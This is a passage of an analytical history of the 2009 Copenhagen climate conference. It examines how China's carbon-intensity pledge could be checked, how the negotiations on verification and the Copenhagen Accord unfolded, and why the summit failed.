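| True growth per year, when officials report 8% | True rise in output | True cut in intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3.17 times | 40% |
| 7.5% | 2.96 times | 36% |
| 7% | 2.76 times | 31% |
| 6% | 2.40 times | 21% |

An error in reported emissions can have the same effect. If output is reported correctly but true emissions in 2020 are 15% higher than reported, the cut again shrinks from 40% to 31%. An error of 15% is at the lower end of the uncertainty range that American scientists gave for Chinese emissions in 2009. A one-point error in a growth rate is also plausible. Guan and colleagues found that emissions grew by an average of 7.5% a year in the national statistics and by 8.5% in the provincial ones.

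The error in the example could also run the other way. If the economy grew faster than reported, China would have cut intensity by more than it claimed. Guan's team found that provincial output figures for 2010 added up to 9% more than the national figure. If officials exaggerated output by 9% in both 2005 and 2020, the errors would cancel out and the measured percentage change in intensity would still be correct. A checker therefore has to look for errors that grow over the period, or for a change of method partway through.

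### What an error in the coal factor does to the total

According to Dialogue Earth's *China's CO2 emissions lower than previously thought*, Chinese data lumped different kinds of coal together, and international agencies then calculated emissions using a factor based on average American and European coal, although much Chinese coal is lower grade and contains less carbon.

The national tables for 2010 give raw coal consumption as 3.16 billion tonnes. If 55% of its weight is carbon, burning it produces

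3.16 × 0.55 × 3.67 ≈ 6.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide

At 50% carbon, the estimate is about 5.8 billion tonnes. A difference of five percentage points in the laboratory measurement of carbon content changes the estimate by about 580 million tonnes, or about 7.5% of the national total that Guan's team calculated for that year.

For an intensity target, using the same wrong factor in 2005 and 2020 matters little, since the error largely cancels. But if the compilers use 55% for 2005 and 50% for 2020, intensity appears to fall by about 7.5% with no change in any factory. A country that had really cut its intensity by 35% could then report a cut of 40% and defend the new factor as more accurate.

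The emission factor for Chinese coal was still in dispute six years after the summit. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production in China* that it was 40% below the IPCC default. Teng and Zhu (2015), two researchers in Beijing, replied that the team had made serious mistakes in its method and energy data.

### Lieberthal's comparison with arms control

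During the summit, Kenneth Lieberthal, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a Wall Street Journal reporter that verifying a climate treaty was likely to be "orders of magnitude more difficult" than verifying an arms control treaty (Power 2009, *Compliance Checks Prove a Big Hurdle*).

The figures support him on checks made from a distance. Cold War treaties limited missiles in silos and on submarines, which satellites could photograph and count. In 2009 a large coal plant changed carbon dioxide levels in the air by a tenth of what the best satellite could reliably detect, and estimates of a whole country's emissions from air measurements could be wrong by more than 100%. China's pledge was to cut emissions relative to economic output, and these instruments could not measure output.

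His comparison is much weaker where a government lets outsiders see its records. Many developed countries estimate the error in their fossil-fuel figures at below 5%, and errors in a trend tend to be smaller than errors in a single year's figure. There is also less to check than it seems. The committee calculated that over 90% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions came from energy and land use, and that fewer than a quarter of countries produced more than 80% of the total.

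A climate treaty can tolerate less accurate data than an arms treaty. A few hidden warheads might change a military balance, but a country that understates its emissions by 3% for a year does the climate little harm. Even data as poor as China's could have distinguished a 40% cut in emissions intensity from no cut, though not from a 31% cut. That difference might matter a good deal to a senator deciding whether China had kept its word.

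So Lieberthal was right about how hard it is to check an unwilling country, but he overstated the difficulty when the country is willing. He seems to have seen the distinction himself, since he told Power that China's main concern was sovereignty and "a desire not to allow others to dictate what they see".

### What foreign reviewers could have added

In the expert reviews that industrialised countries already underwent, reviewers compared a country's emissions inventory with figures from international agencies, but did not rebuild it or test it against independent measurements. For China, that comparison would have been partly circular, since the agencies' figures came from China.

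Even so, reviewers could have asked questions that satellites could not answer, such as why the provinces together reported more coal than the national total. They could have requested the survey returns behind each figure and laboratory tests of coal from the main mines. The rules for industrialised countries also required a government that changed its method to recalculate earlier years, which would have blocked the switch of coal factors described above. Reviewers could also have asked how statisticians calculated economic growth. Todd Stern, the American climate envoy, pointed out that countries already accepted scrutiny from the International Monetary Fund, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enforcement of nations' reduction promises is an obstacle at climate talks*.

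The committee estimated that spending about $11 million over five years would significantly improve the inventories of ten of the largest developing emitters, including China. It estimated that replacing the lost American satellite would cost $278 million.

On-site inspection would have added less than commonly assumed. A foreign inspector with a few days' access to a few Chinese plants would have learned a lot about those plants but very little about national emissions. At 828 American power plants, researchers compared smokestack readings with estimates from the fuel burned. The two differed by an average of 16.6% at individual plants but by only 1.4% in total, because the errors mostly cancelled.

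Outsiders already reviewed some Chinese projects. Under a Kyoto Protocol scheme, investors from rich countries received tradable credits for funding emission cuts in poorer ones, and a UN panel vetted the projects. Power reported that the panel had accused China of manipulating the scheme, and that Chinese officials called its procedures opaque and unfair. Foreign review could evidently uncover suspected abuse in China, but it could also lead to the kind of public accusation that Beijing wanted to avoid.

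A domestic audit, which China preferred, could have covered much of the same technical ground, with auditors who knew the local coal industry far better, but it would have been less independent. Guan and colleagues wrote that other government agencies often put pressure on China's statistics departments to supply convenient numbers. The problem is not unique to China. Pieter Tans, an American government scientist, told Power that governments which promise cuts don't want to be seen to fail, so they are inclined to "slant their emissions numbers somewhat".

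Foreign review would have been good at catching careless or inconsistent figures, but poor at detecting a government that falsified its coal, output and trade figures together and kept them consistent. To detect that, outsiders needed measurements that did not rely on Chinese reporting. The committee expected useful ones within about five years, in time for a target due in 2020.

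## 7 to 19 December 2009: the conference, the compromise on checking and the failure to adopt it

Connie Hedegaard, the Danish minister who presided over the conference, told the opening session on 7 December that leaders expected to adopt a global agreement in eleven days. Negotiators made some progress on technology and forests, but were still repeating their positions on emission cuts, and on who would check them, when the leaders arrived.

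### Two tracks and a leaked draft

The two working groups still met separately, one on further Kyoto targets and the other, under the convention, on everything else. Australia, speaking for a coalition of non-EU industrialised countries that included the United States, wanted both sets of talks to lead to a single new treaty. Sudan, which chaired the G-77, wanted two separate agreements.

China had a practical interest in keeping the two tracks separate. In *When China said “no”*, an article for the environmental news site Dialogue Earth, Cao explains that China did not have to accept compulsory reductions under two tracks, whereas a merged treaty could have brought much tighter limits. She writes that the dispute hardened in October, when the European Union changed its position on the two tracks.

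On 8 December the Guardian, a British newspaper, published a draft agreement that Danish officials had written and shown to a few governments. Many delegates from developing countries saw it as a plan to drop the Kyoto Protocol and settle the outcome without them. Denmark's later attempts to introduce compromise texts met with the same suspicion.

On the opening day of the summit, the US National Security Agency said in a document that it would keep American policymakers informed about other countries' preparations and goals. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked the document, and the Danish newspaper Information and the Huffington Post published it in January 2014. It is good evidence that the agency meant to spy on other delegations, but it does not establish what the negotiators learned from any spying or whether this affected the talks.

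The Chinese delegation had a more mundane grievance. Security kept its lead negotiator out of the building for three days, according to *Final Copenhagen wrap-up* (2009), an article Prospect magazine published a few days after the summit.

Developing countries disagreed over whether to negotiate a new protocol. On 9 December Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, asked the conference to take up proposals for a new, legally binding protocol alongside Kyoto. Other small island states supported the request. China, India and Saudi Arabia opposed any new protocol, and China urged delegates to focus on carrying out existing commitments. Hedegaard consulted for ten days and found no consensus, so the proposals passed to the next year's agenda.

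### The group on emission cuts stalls

In the convention group, the United States, Australia and Canada called for international measurement, reporting and verification (MRV) of developing countries' actions. Many developing countries replied that each country should do this domestically. Delegates also disagreed about who should pay for the developing countries' actions and whether to list actions and support in a common registry. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that delegates mainly restated their positions. They discussed the hardest category, actions that developing countries took without outside help, in bilateral meetings.

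On Monday 14 December developing countries briefly walked out because they feared that industrialised countries were retreating from their promises. The next day Todd Stern, the American climate envoy, said that independent observers should verify China's commitments. *US-China showdown still looms over climate talks*, an Associated Press report (Heilprin and Anna, 2009), also quoted him as saying that no environmentally sound agreement could even begin without significant Chinese participation. He ruled out a larger American emissions cut because the American offer depended on the bill before Congress.

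In Beijing that day, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Jiang Yu responded that rich countries had an obligation to provide financial support, which she called "the key condition" for success in Copenhagen. Washington did not think China itself needed climate aid. Stern and Jiang were each pressing the other side on the part of the deal it least wanted to discuss.

Some of the people involved thought the dispute was partly a misunderstanding. Dialogue Earth's *Sino-American Entanglement/Misunderstanding over MRV* quoted John Kerry, the Democratic senator leading the work on the climate bill, as saying that the United States did not want to send inspectors and was asking for an exchange of information. David Doniger of NRDC, the American environmental group, said the same about factory inspections. His colleague Alex Wang, who ran its environmental law programme in China, thought Beijing was worrying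 needlessly about its sovereignty. But the article also noted that neither government had defined the oversight in dispute, so Chinese officials had only these three people's assurances that it would be harmless.

The convention group's last session began at 4:45 a.m. on Wednesday 16 December. The American delegate asked for square brackets, which mark wording that at least one government rejects, around the whole section on developing countries' cuts. He also asked for a second option containing "alternatives suggested by parties". For developed countries, he wanted to replace the proposed range of collective cuts with an "x", defined in a footnote as the sum of whatever each country offered. He said the new system had to be very different from Kyoto's, with countries choosing their own actions and carrying them out under domestic law.

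That request helps explain how the two governments could reach a compromise on Friday. The American model of self-chosen, domestically enforced targets was close to what China wanted for itself, but the United States wanted to add international checks. At 6:30 a.m. the group gave up on finishing the text and forwarded it to the conference as "unfinished business".

Later that morning Hedegaard resigned the presidency to Lars Løkke Rasmussen, the Danish prime minister, and stayed on as his special representative. She then announced that the Danes would table two new texts. Delegates protested that they had not yet considered the texts their own groups had produced. The full session due at 1 p.m. began at 10 p.m., when its acting chair explained that Rasmussen was "consulting on how to conduct consultations". On Thursday morning Rasmussen gave way and agreed to use the groups' texts.

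Drafting resumed only on Thursday afternoon, more than a day after it had stopped, as over a hundred leaders were arriving. Late that evening the Chilean diplomat in charge of the talks on emission cuts reported that positions on many paragraphs were fixed. The Zimbabwean official responsible for the registry said that ministers or leaders would have to settle what to do about actions that developing countries took on their own. The European Union and others wanted to hand the political questions to a small group, but Sudan, Bolivia and Venezuela objected to a process that left most countries out. The drafting groups met again at 3 a.m. on Friday, and most had little to report.

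### A hundred billion dollars, on condition

Hillary Clinton, the American secretary of state, prepared the ground for an offer in a newspaper article of 15 December, two days before she made it. According to the US State Department's summary, *Secretary Clinton Calls for Broad Operational Agreement on Climate Change* (2009), she considered it essential that all the major economies put forward strong national actions and agree to a system that gave "full transparency" about whether they were carrying them out.

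Clinton arrived in Copenhagen on Thursday 17 December and spoke to reporters a few hours later. She said the United States would work with other countries toward "jointly mobilizing $100 billion a year by 2020" for developing countries. Democracy Now!'s *US Proposes Conditional $100B Annual Climate Aid Fund* (2009) quotes her condition, which was a strong accord in which all major economies stood behind meaningful actions and provided full transparency about them. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Clinton Says Lack of Transparency is a “Deal Breaker”*, a blog post by an American environmental group, reports her adding that a refusal even to commit to pursuing transparency would be "a kind of deal breaker". The post also describes her as demanding binding cuts from all countries, but the words it quotes do not go that far.

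Clinton's offer set a goal for a group of countries without giving an American share, and the money could include private investment. On the opening day Sweden, speaking for the European Union, had already put the need at about €100 billion a year by 2020. The offer mattered because the United States had so far named no long-term sum. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, welcomed it within hours, according to Science News' *U.S. backs $100-billion-a-year plan for climate adaptation*.

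China was not in line for much of this money, so the condition put pressure on it indirectly. If Beijing refused transparency, the poorest members of its own negotiating bloc stood to lose the fund. Clinton also left room for compromise by asking for "transparency", the term Obama and Hu had already used in their November statement, rather than verification.

In *Diplomatic frenzy at final day of UN climate talks*, Casey and Loven (2009) of the Associated Press wrote that China followed her announcement the same day with an offer to open its reporting on emission cuts to international review, which they called a concession. If "international review" accurately described the offer, Beijing had moved a long way from the BASIC position of November. Negotiators had still not settled the matter by Friday. In *Obama Presses China for Accountability on Climate*, Cooper and Broder (2009) of the New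 York Times described the talks as apparently "locked over the verification measures" with only hours to go.

### Why Wen Jiabao stayed away

Accounts of the last day differ from Thursday evening onward, when Queen Margrethe of Denmark gave a dinner for the leaders. Rapp, Schwägerl and Traufetter (2010), in *How China and India Sabotaged the UN Climate Summit*, a reconstruction for the German magazine Der Spiegel, say that the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, heard a rumour there that the American government had scheduled an important round of talks without inviting him personally. He took offence, they write, and stayed in his hotel room for much of the rest of the conference. Wen sent He Yafei, a vice foreign minister, to the leaders' meeting that night.

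Xinhua, China's official news agency, gave a similar reason but presented it as fact. According to Cao's summary, Xinhua reported that Wen had not been invited to secret talks that the United States initiated and that took place on Thursday evening and early on Friday. India's climate envoy, Shyam Saran, made the same complaint at a press conference on Friday afternoon. Western reports cited by Cao said instead that Wen refused to join Obama because he was unhappy about the American demand for verification.

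The missing invitation is the better supported explanation for Wen's anger, since a German and a Chinese account agree that it caused the offence and an Indian official mentioned it publicly that day. Nobody has shown that the United States left Wen out on purpose. He could also have been angry about both things. China took part in the night meeting through He Yafei, so the grievance was more about rank and courtesy than exclusion.

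Wen was also more visible on Friday than Rapp and colleagues imply. In *Obama Urges Action, Meets With Chinese Premier*, Hoch (2009) reported for the American broadcaster PBS that Wen was in the main hall that morning among the leaders waiting for the others to finish. He gave a speech, met Obama privately for nearly an hour, and joined the BASIC leaders in the evening, but he missed the two meetings of the larger group of leaders.

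### Friday's speeches

Obama went straight into the first of those meetings when he arrived. The Los Angeles Times' *In Copenhagen, Obama urges action* printed the White House's list of participants: Obama, seventeen other leaders and a Chinese vice foreign minister. Afterwards the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, told reporters that China was holding up progress. Andreas Carlgren, the Swedish minister negotiating for the European Union, blamed China for "blocking again and again" and the United States for making its aid offer so late.

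President Lula of Brazil told the full conference that it would take a miracle to reach an agreement, and offered Brazilian money to help poorer countries cope with the costs of global warming. Wen said that meeting China's carbon-intensity target would take "tremendous efforts" and promised to "honor our word with real action", but he did not raise the target.

Obama spoke at 12:32 p.m. and also kept to his existing offer. In *Remarks at a Plenary Session of the United Nations Climate Change Conference* (2009), he called for national cuts, a way to review whether countries were keeping their promises, and finance. He answered China's objection to review in its own terms, saying that the measures "need not be intrusive or infringe upon sovereignty". But he said that without such accountability an agreement would be "empty words on a page", and that the United States would support the $100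 billion goal "if—and only if" it formed part of the broader accord.

Delegates received the speech coolly. One from Papua New Guinea complained that Obama had offered nothing more on emissions or money. Obama and Wen then met privately. An American official, speaking anonymously, said they had taken "a step forward" and told their aides to keep working on a text.

### The recording

A second meeting of leaders that afternoon was recorded by accident. Der Spiegel obtained two sound files, covering about an hour and a half, and published extracts in May 2010. The leaders were trying to finish a short text that a smaller group had drafted overnight. It included a goal of halving global emissions by 2050 from the 1990 level, and left blanks, marked X and Y, for the 2020 targets of industrialised and emerging countries.

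He Yafei asked for more time. Merkel objected that they could not announce fine words and leave the placeholders X and Y empty for another year. An Indian delegate accused the Europeans of prejudging options, and Merkel replied that India did not want anything legally binding. Jens Stoltenberg, the Norwegian prime minister, said that India itself had proposed including figures for the industrialised countries. Merkel argued that even if developed countries stopped emitting carbon dioxide, developing countries would still have to cut their emissions to keep warming below two degrees. He Yafei answered that China could not accept the 50% goal.

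Merkel's point explains the Chinese refusal rather well. Lü Xuedu, a Chinese delegate whom Cao quotes, put global emissions in 1990 at 21 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so halving them would leave 10.5 billion tonnes for the whole world. China alone had emitted about 6 billion tonnes in 2005. If its economy grew by 8% a year and it kept its promise on carbon intensity exactly, its emissions in 2020 would come to

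6 × 1.74 ≈ 10.4 billion tonnes with a 45% cut in intensity

6 × 1.90 ≈ 11.4 billion tonnes with a 40% cut

Under China's own pledge, its emissions in 2020 could have equalled the entire world's allowance for 2050. Everyone in the room could work out that the halving goal implied a number for China, though it did not assign one.

Sarkozy accused China of hypocrisy for expecting commitments from others while refusing to make them itself. He Yafei replied that he tried to avoid such words, and that industrialised countries had produced over 80% of emissions in the past 200 years. Obama argued that rich countries could not persuade their voters to cut emissions and send money abroad without "a sense of mutuality". Obama also remarked that a premier somewhere in the building was giving the Chinese envoy instructions, then suggested seeking a solution "outside of this multilateral setting". He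 Yafei asked for a break to consult Wen, and Rasmussen adjourned the meeting for forty minutes, until half past four, but it never resumed.

Readers of the extracts have disagreed about who was at fault. The American magazine Mother Jones (2010) took them as confirmation that China and India were simply unwilling to commit themselves. Dialogue Earth's *Recording reveals dramatic Copenhagen closing* faulted the United States as well, because Obama used the deadlock to move toward the non-binding arrangement he preferred. In *How the Sausage is Made* (2012), a political scientist writing for the blog Duck of Minerva found it telling that nearly all the leaders said in private what one would have expected of them.

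Mark Lynas, a British journalist who attended the closed talks as a member of the Maldives delegation, had already published his account in the Guardian shortly after the summit. He wrote that he was in the room and saw China wreck the negotiations. The recording supports him on the 50% goal, which He Yafei plainly rejected, but it doesn't prove that China intended to wreck the talks. Lynas was also there on behalf of a low-lying island state with a strong interest in the 50% goal. Prospect's article, a reply to Lynas, reported that its writer had met few people in Copenhagen who thought China had come to prevent a deal. It quoted a lawyer working for an eastern European delegation, who said the Chinese were afraid of losing Kyoto.

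None of the exchanges that Der Spiegel printed concerns verification. The magazine published only part of the ninety minutes, so the leaders may have discussed it at another point. Their sharpest arguments that afternoon were about targets and whether anything would be legally binding.

### Obama and the four BASIC leaders

Wen, Singh of India, Lula and Jacob Zuma of South Africa met in a room the Indian delegation had reserved one floor down. Shortly before 7 p.m. Obama walked in. American officials told the New York Times that he had "burst into" the meeting, according to a copy of the report on the website of GENI, an energy institute. Rapp and colleagues use nearly the same expression. Clinton, who went with him, and Obama later described this in their memoirs, *Hard Choices* (2014) and *A Promised Land* (2020), as a surprise entry that rescued the talks. These accounts come from Obama,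 his secretary of state and his staff, and they all make him look decisive.

Obama gave a plainer account that night in *The President's News Conference in Copenhagen, Denmark* (2009), which began at 10:30 p.m. He said he had met the four leaders and "that's where we agreed" to list national actions and to report on them, with international consultations and analysis. By this account, the five leaders settled the dispute over checking at that meeting. But aides had been working on the wording since at least the early afternoon, so the leaders may only have approved text that others had prepared.

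Rapp and colleagues stress what the five leaders removed from the draft, above all the concrete targets that the Europeans wanted. Other provisions had appeared in drafts during the day, according to Casey and Loven, and are missing from the final text:

- cuts of at least 80% by rich countries by 2050
- cuts by developing countries of 15% to 30% below their expected emissions
- a deadline, in December 2010 at the latest, for a legally binding treaty

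It is not certain which of these were dropped in the evening meeting. The clause on developing countries had been dropped by the time Casey and Loven filed their report.

When a reporter asked whether verification would remain a source of friction with China, Obama said it was not going to be the problem. He said the new procedure would reveal much of what the United States needed to know, and that satellites could monitor "a lot of what takes place". Satellites could monitor forests and new power stations, but not yet carbon dioxide emissions. Obama had asked for accountability at noon and had reason, by late evening, to present the compromise as sufficient.

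Obama was more candid about enforcement. Nothing in the deal was legally binding, and he acknowledged that people would ask what would stop everyone from missing their goals ten years later. He answered that Kyoto had been binding and countries had fallen short anyway. With a snowstorm threatening Washington, he flew home before the other delegations had voted on the text.

### What paragraphs 4 and 5 required

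The fourth and fifth paragraphs of UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009) contain the settlement on checking. The treatment of each promise depended on who made it and who paid for it:

| Promise | Who checks | Under whose rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries' emission cuts | International MRV | Existing and future guidelines of the COP |
| Rich countries' finance | International MRV | Existing and future guidelines of the COP |
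| Developing countries' actions with foreign support | International MRV | Guidelines of the COP |
| Developing countries' actions without foreign support | Domestic MRV, then international consultations and analysis (ICA) | "Clearly defined guidelines", with no author named |

Paragraph 4 changed little about how the United States and other rich countries accounted for their emissions, since expert teams already reviewed their inventories. It did add checks on finance, as developing countries had demanded since Bali, so that rich countries' support would be open to the same scrutiny as developing countries' own actions. Rich countries would enter their 2020 targets in an appendix by 31 January 2010, each with its own base year. The paragraph gave no collective figure, so the American "x" had in effect prevailed.

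Under the Copenhagen Accord, rich countries "commit to implement" their targets, while paragraph 5 says developing countries "will implement" actions, in keeping with the convention article that makes developing countries' efforts depend on help from rich ones. Developing countries' own authorities would check those actions and report the result every two years in a national communication, along with an emissions inventory. This was a considerable change for China, which had published one inventory in the convention's seventeen years.

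Foreign governments and experts would be involved at the next step, when developing countries reported on their actions "with provisions for international consultations and analysis", under guidelines that would "ensure that national sovereignty is respected". These consultations and analysis cover the reports as a whole, without distinguishing supported from unsupported actions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary describes unsupported actions as subject to domestic MRV, but the Accord puts all developing countries' actions under domestic MRV and adds international MRV for the supported ones. The drafters did not explain how to treat a Chinese wind farm with, say, a tenth of its funding from abroad.

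They left larger gaps in ICA itself:

- whether experts or governments would do the analysis
- whether anyone would publish a finding
- how often it would take place
- whether outsiders could ask for the data behind a report

The answers would determine whether ICA was more like a conversation with foreign experts, as the sovereignty clause suggested, or the expert review that industrialised countries already underwent. The paragraph did not name a body to write the guidelines, so China and the United States would have to negotiate those too.

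The wording had softened in stages during the last days of the conference. Some of the earlier versions survive only as reporters paraphrased them:

| When | Who | How outsiders would check China's own actions |
|---|---|---|
| First week | United States, Australia, Canada | International MRV |
| First week | Many developing countries | Domestic MRV only |
| 15 December | Stern | Independent verification |
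| 17 December | Clinton | "Full transparency" |
| 17 December | China, as Casey and Loven reported it | International review of its reporting |
| 18 December, midday | Obama | A "mechanism to review" promises, without intrusion |
| 18 December, evening | The Accord | Domestic MRV, with "consultations and analysis" |

The final text uses "verification" only for what China's own authorities would do, and the word "review" was dropped from the rules on China's actions. In return, China agreed to put its reports before foreigners. Ramesh had said in November that BASIC would refuse to do this for actions its members paid for themselves.

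The Accord gave Washington part of what it had proposed in the autumn: a regular report, though every two years instead of every year, and an international list of actions. Washington did not get a clear promise of independent expert review or public questioning. The Accord was also weaker in one respect than the compromise Breidenich and Bodansky had suggested in the spring, under which domestic auditors would have followed guidelines agreed by the COP. Paragraph 5 provides such guidelines for the national communications, but not for the domestic checks.

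Obama told reporters that ICA would resemble the World Trade Organization's (WTO) examination of its members' policies. In those reviews, officials publish a report on a country's trade policy and other members question it. The comparison fits the discussion stage fairly well, but the Accord had nothing like the WTO's separate procedure for settling disputes, in which a member that breaks the rules may face retaliation.

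Paragraph 8 turned Clinton's offer into a shared goal for developed countries, which would aim to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 "in the context of meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation". It dropped her reference to "all major economies" and the word "full", and gave no one the authority to judge whether the condition had been met. Rich countries also promised nearly $30 billion for 2010 to 2012, without the transparency condition.

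### The last session, from 3 a.m. on Saturday

Most delegates waited in and around the main hall while a small group negotiated. Leaders announced the deal before the conference had seen it, so they learned of it from the news. At 3 a.m. on 19 December Rasmussen presented the Accord as the work of a "representative group of leaders", asked delegates to adopt it, and gave them an hour to read it and consult.

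The opening lines made matters worse by attributing the Accord to over a hundred delegations that had not taken part in drafting it. In the version Rasmussen tabled, the heads of state and other heads of delegation "present at" the conference "have agreed on" the Accord.

Six countries stand out as objectors in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary of the session:

| Country | On process | On temperature and science | On money |
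|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | Leaders announced the deal before bringing it to the conference | No scientific basis, and no guarantee that Kyoto would continue | No international insurance scheme; "our future is not for sale" |
| Venezuela | Only 25 of 192 countries took part, and nobody gave the Danes a mandate | | |
| Bolivia | An hour to decide on millions of lives; an imposed text | Wanted a limit of 1°C | Wanted 6% of rich countries' output for adaptation |
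| Cuba | Backed Bolivia | | Called the offer of money for adoption "blackmail" |
| Nicaragua | Wanted to treat the text as a submission by its authors | | |
| Sudan | | Two degrees would condemn Africa | Called the $100 billion "a bribe" |

Sudan's delegate compared the two-degree limit with the Holocaust, and Britain, Mexico, Norway and others called on him to withdraw the remark. Sudan chaired the G-77 but did not speak for all poor countries. Ethiopia for the African Union, Lesotho for the least developed countries and Grenada for the small island states all backed the Accord. The delegate of the Maldives wanted a limit of 1.5°C but supported the text anyway, and pleaded with other developing countries not to let it fail.

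No delegate in that summary objected to the rules on checking. The summary covers most of a day's debate in a few pages, so it leaves things out, but reporters who had followed the subject for two weeks are unlikely to have missed a dispute over MRV. The six objectors also had little to fear from the rules. Sudan and Tuvalu were least developed countries, which could act voluntarily under paragraph 5, and none of the six was a large emitter whose figures American senators cared about.

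Delegates then tried to find a status for the document short of adoption. Nicaragua suggested issuing it as a "miscellaneous" paper, the category in which the UN reprints governments' submissions. Rasmussen agreed on condition that Nicaragua drop its proposal to suspend the conference instead of closing it, which it did. India's delegate objected that Rasmussen needed permission before listing countries as authors, and that a text India's prime minister had negotiated did not belong among miscellaneous papers.

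British and other delegates pressed for a full decision that would record the objections. Britain's representative said the alternative was "wrecking the conference". A Saudi delegate called the session the worst of its kind he had ever attended. Rasmussen reminded delegates that UN practice required consensus, which he did not have, and suspended the session at 8:03 a.m.

Ban Ki-moon, the UN secretary-general, helped look for a solution on the conference floor. At 10:35 Philip Weech, the conference's Bahamian vice-president, proposed that the COP "take note" of the Accord and attach it to the decision, with the names of the countries that supported it, and delegates agreed. The Accord's opening then changed to match. In the later version, UNFCCC's *The Copenhagen Accord* (2009), the leaders who "have agreed" are those of "the following delegations", with a space for a list.

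The American delegate said the Accord had "five or six" opponents and asked the secretariat to set up a procedure for countries to associate themselves with it. China's delegate said he was not sure of the legal significance of associating with something that a "very small group" had negotiated. The secretariat had no official list of the group's participants. Venezuela had counted 25 countries and the United States about 30.

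The remark was accurate but odd, because Wen had sat in the smallest group. South Africa, another of the five countries in Friday evening's meeting, also asked the conference to record that the Accord had come about outside the convention's process. The American delegate said he was curious to know how countries that had been in the room and now contested the result understood the words "have agreed".

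China may have wanted to stay on good terms with the developing countries that felt shut out. Its delegate also opposed a request from Australia and others that the COP help implement the Accord. They had cited a convention article on measures that the parties adopt, and China answered that the article did not apply because the parties had not adopted the Accord. Without the COP's involvement, paragraph 5 would remain a promise among the Accord's supporters, and no one would write the guidelines for consultations and analysis.

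The COP extended the working groups' mandates for another year, until the next conference in Mexico, and closed at 2:14 p.m. Governments had until 31 January 2010 to fill in the Accord's two blank appendices.

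## Why the summit failed: the explanations tested against the record

Governments and commentators began blaming one another as soon as the conference closed. Ed Miliband, the British climate secretary, wrote that China had vetoed both of the proposed emissions goals for 2050, according to Insurance Journal (2009). A commentary in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, which Conrad (2012), in *China in Copenhagen*, cites, held that developed countries had brought the talks to the brink of failure. Both treat the failure as one event with one culprit. In fact three things went wrong, and they had different causes:

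- Governments did not agree on a legally binding treaty.
- Their targets for 2020 were weak, and they set no emissions goal for 2050.
- The COP did not adopt the Accord.

One way to test an explanation is to imagine the obstacle gone and ask what governments would then have done. The answers are judgements about events that never happened, so the table gives them only roughly:

| If this obstacle had been absent | A binding treaty? | Stronger targets? | Adoption by the COP? |
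|---|---|---|---|
| The dispute over verification | No | No | No |
| China's refusal of binding and long-term limits | Unlikely, because of the Senate | Yes for 2050, probably not for 2020 | No |
| The small American offer and the Senate behind it | Unlikely, because of China | Possibly for 2020 | No |
| The Danish presidency's handling | No | No | Possibly |
| The two-track mandate | No | No | Doubtful |
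| The consensus rule | No | No | Almost certainly |

Scholars also disagree about how badly the summit failed. Daniel Bodansky, the law professor who had co-written the Pew Center's study of verification, thought Copenhagen had clearly failed to do what the climate required but had achieved about as much as anyone could reasonably have expected (*The International Climate Change Regime*, Harvard Project on Climate Agreements policy brief, October 2010). Radoslav Dimitrov, who attended as a government delegate, called the result worse than the worst case his side had imagined (*Inside Copenhagen*, 2010). The two verdicts are compatible because Bodansky measured the result against what was politically possible and Dimitrov against what delegates had hoped for.

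### No binding treaty

Most governments had given up on a treaty before the conference opened. Hunter (2010), in *Implications of the Copenhagen Accord for Global Climate Governance*, recalls that leaders at an Asia-Pacific economic meeting in November announced that Copenhagen should produce only a "political" deal. The American proposal of May 2009 was already vague about legal form. It described an "implementing agreement" that would allow legally binding approaches but commit no one to them.

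In Bodansky's view, the United States and China disagreed about the basic design of any treaty. American negotiators insisted that developed and developing countries both take on legal commitments, though these could differ greatly in content and strictness. Chinese negotiators would not accept any legal commitment to limit emissions, however mild. The countries that already had Kyoto targets refused to take on new ones unless the United States and the large emerging economies also accepted binding commitments.

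Even if Chinese negotiators had accepted every American demand on verification, this disagreement would have remained. Outsiders would have reviewed China's reports more strictly, but its pledge would still have been voluntary.

A Chinese offer of a binding target would have gone further, since it would have met the main condition of the Byrd–Hagel resolution. But a treaty also needed 67 votes in the Senate, and Obama's supporters there did not yet have the 60 they needed to pass an ordinary climate law. In *The Copenhagen Challenge*, an article sharply critical of American tactics, Lee and Johnston (2010) attribute the delay to Republican obstruction and to the administration's decision to put health care reform first, neither of which had much to do with China. The United States could easily have signed a treaty in December 2009 and never ratified it, as happened with the Kyoto Protocol.

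If the Senate had passed the climate bill in time, it would have been a tremendous step forward for the United States, according to the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements brief, but Bodansky doubted that it would have changed China's opposition to binding commitments. Either country's position was therefore enough to prevent a treaty. Writers who blame only one of the two countries identify a real obstacle, but they cannot show that removing it would have produced a treaty.

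Cao, the Chinese journalist, reached a similar conclusion. She thought it unrealistic to believe that a binding deal would have followed if China had not refused, because the American offer was too small for others to accept. She compared the summit with the Doha round of world trade talks, which had stalled even though China was not one of the main players. In her view, no single country or bloc could push an agreement through any longer.

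The two-track mandate is a weaker explanation. In *The Runaway Summit* (2010), a history of the Danish presidency based on interviews with its officials, Per Meilstrup records that many observers feared in 2007 that two tracks would lock rich and poor countries into their known positions. Merging the tracks would have saved time. But China and India wanted two tracks because the Kyoto track put binding duties only on rich countries, and the United States wanted one for the same reason. Any country that gave way on the number of tracks would therefore also have given way on which countries should have binding duties.

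### Weak targets for 2020

No major emitter improved its offer during the two weeks. Hunter describes the result as a series of unilateral press releases, in which each country announced what it was willing to do. Governments bargained only over money, technology, reporting and verification. Verification may have become so prominent partly because it was one of the few matters on which a negotiator could still win or lose something.

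Even if China had accepted full expert review, the United States would not have raised its target during the conference. Stern had tied that target to the bill before Congress, and no other government offered deeper cuts in return for better checks on China.

The American offer probably mattered more, and its effect on the European Union is the clearest case of one offer limiting another. The Union had said it would cut more deeply if others made comparable efforts, so a much larger American cut might have raised the Union's target from 20% to 30%.

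Passing the climate bill would not have been enough, though. The House version contained the same cut Obama was already offering, so the law would have made his offer more believable but no bigger. To offer more, he would have needed a more ambitious Congress.

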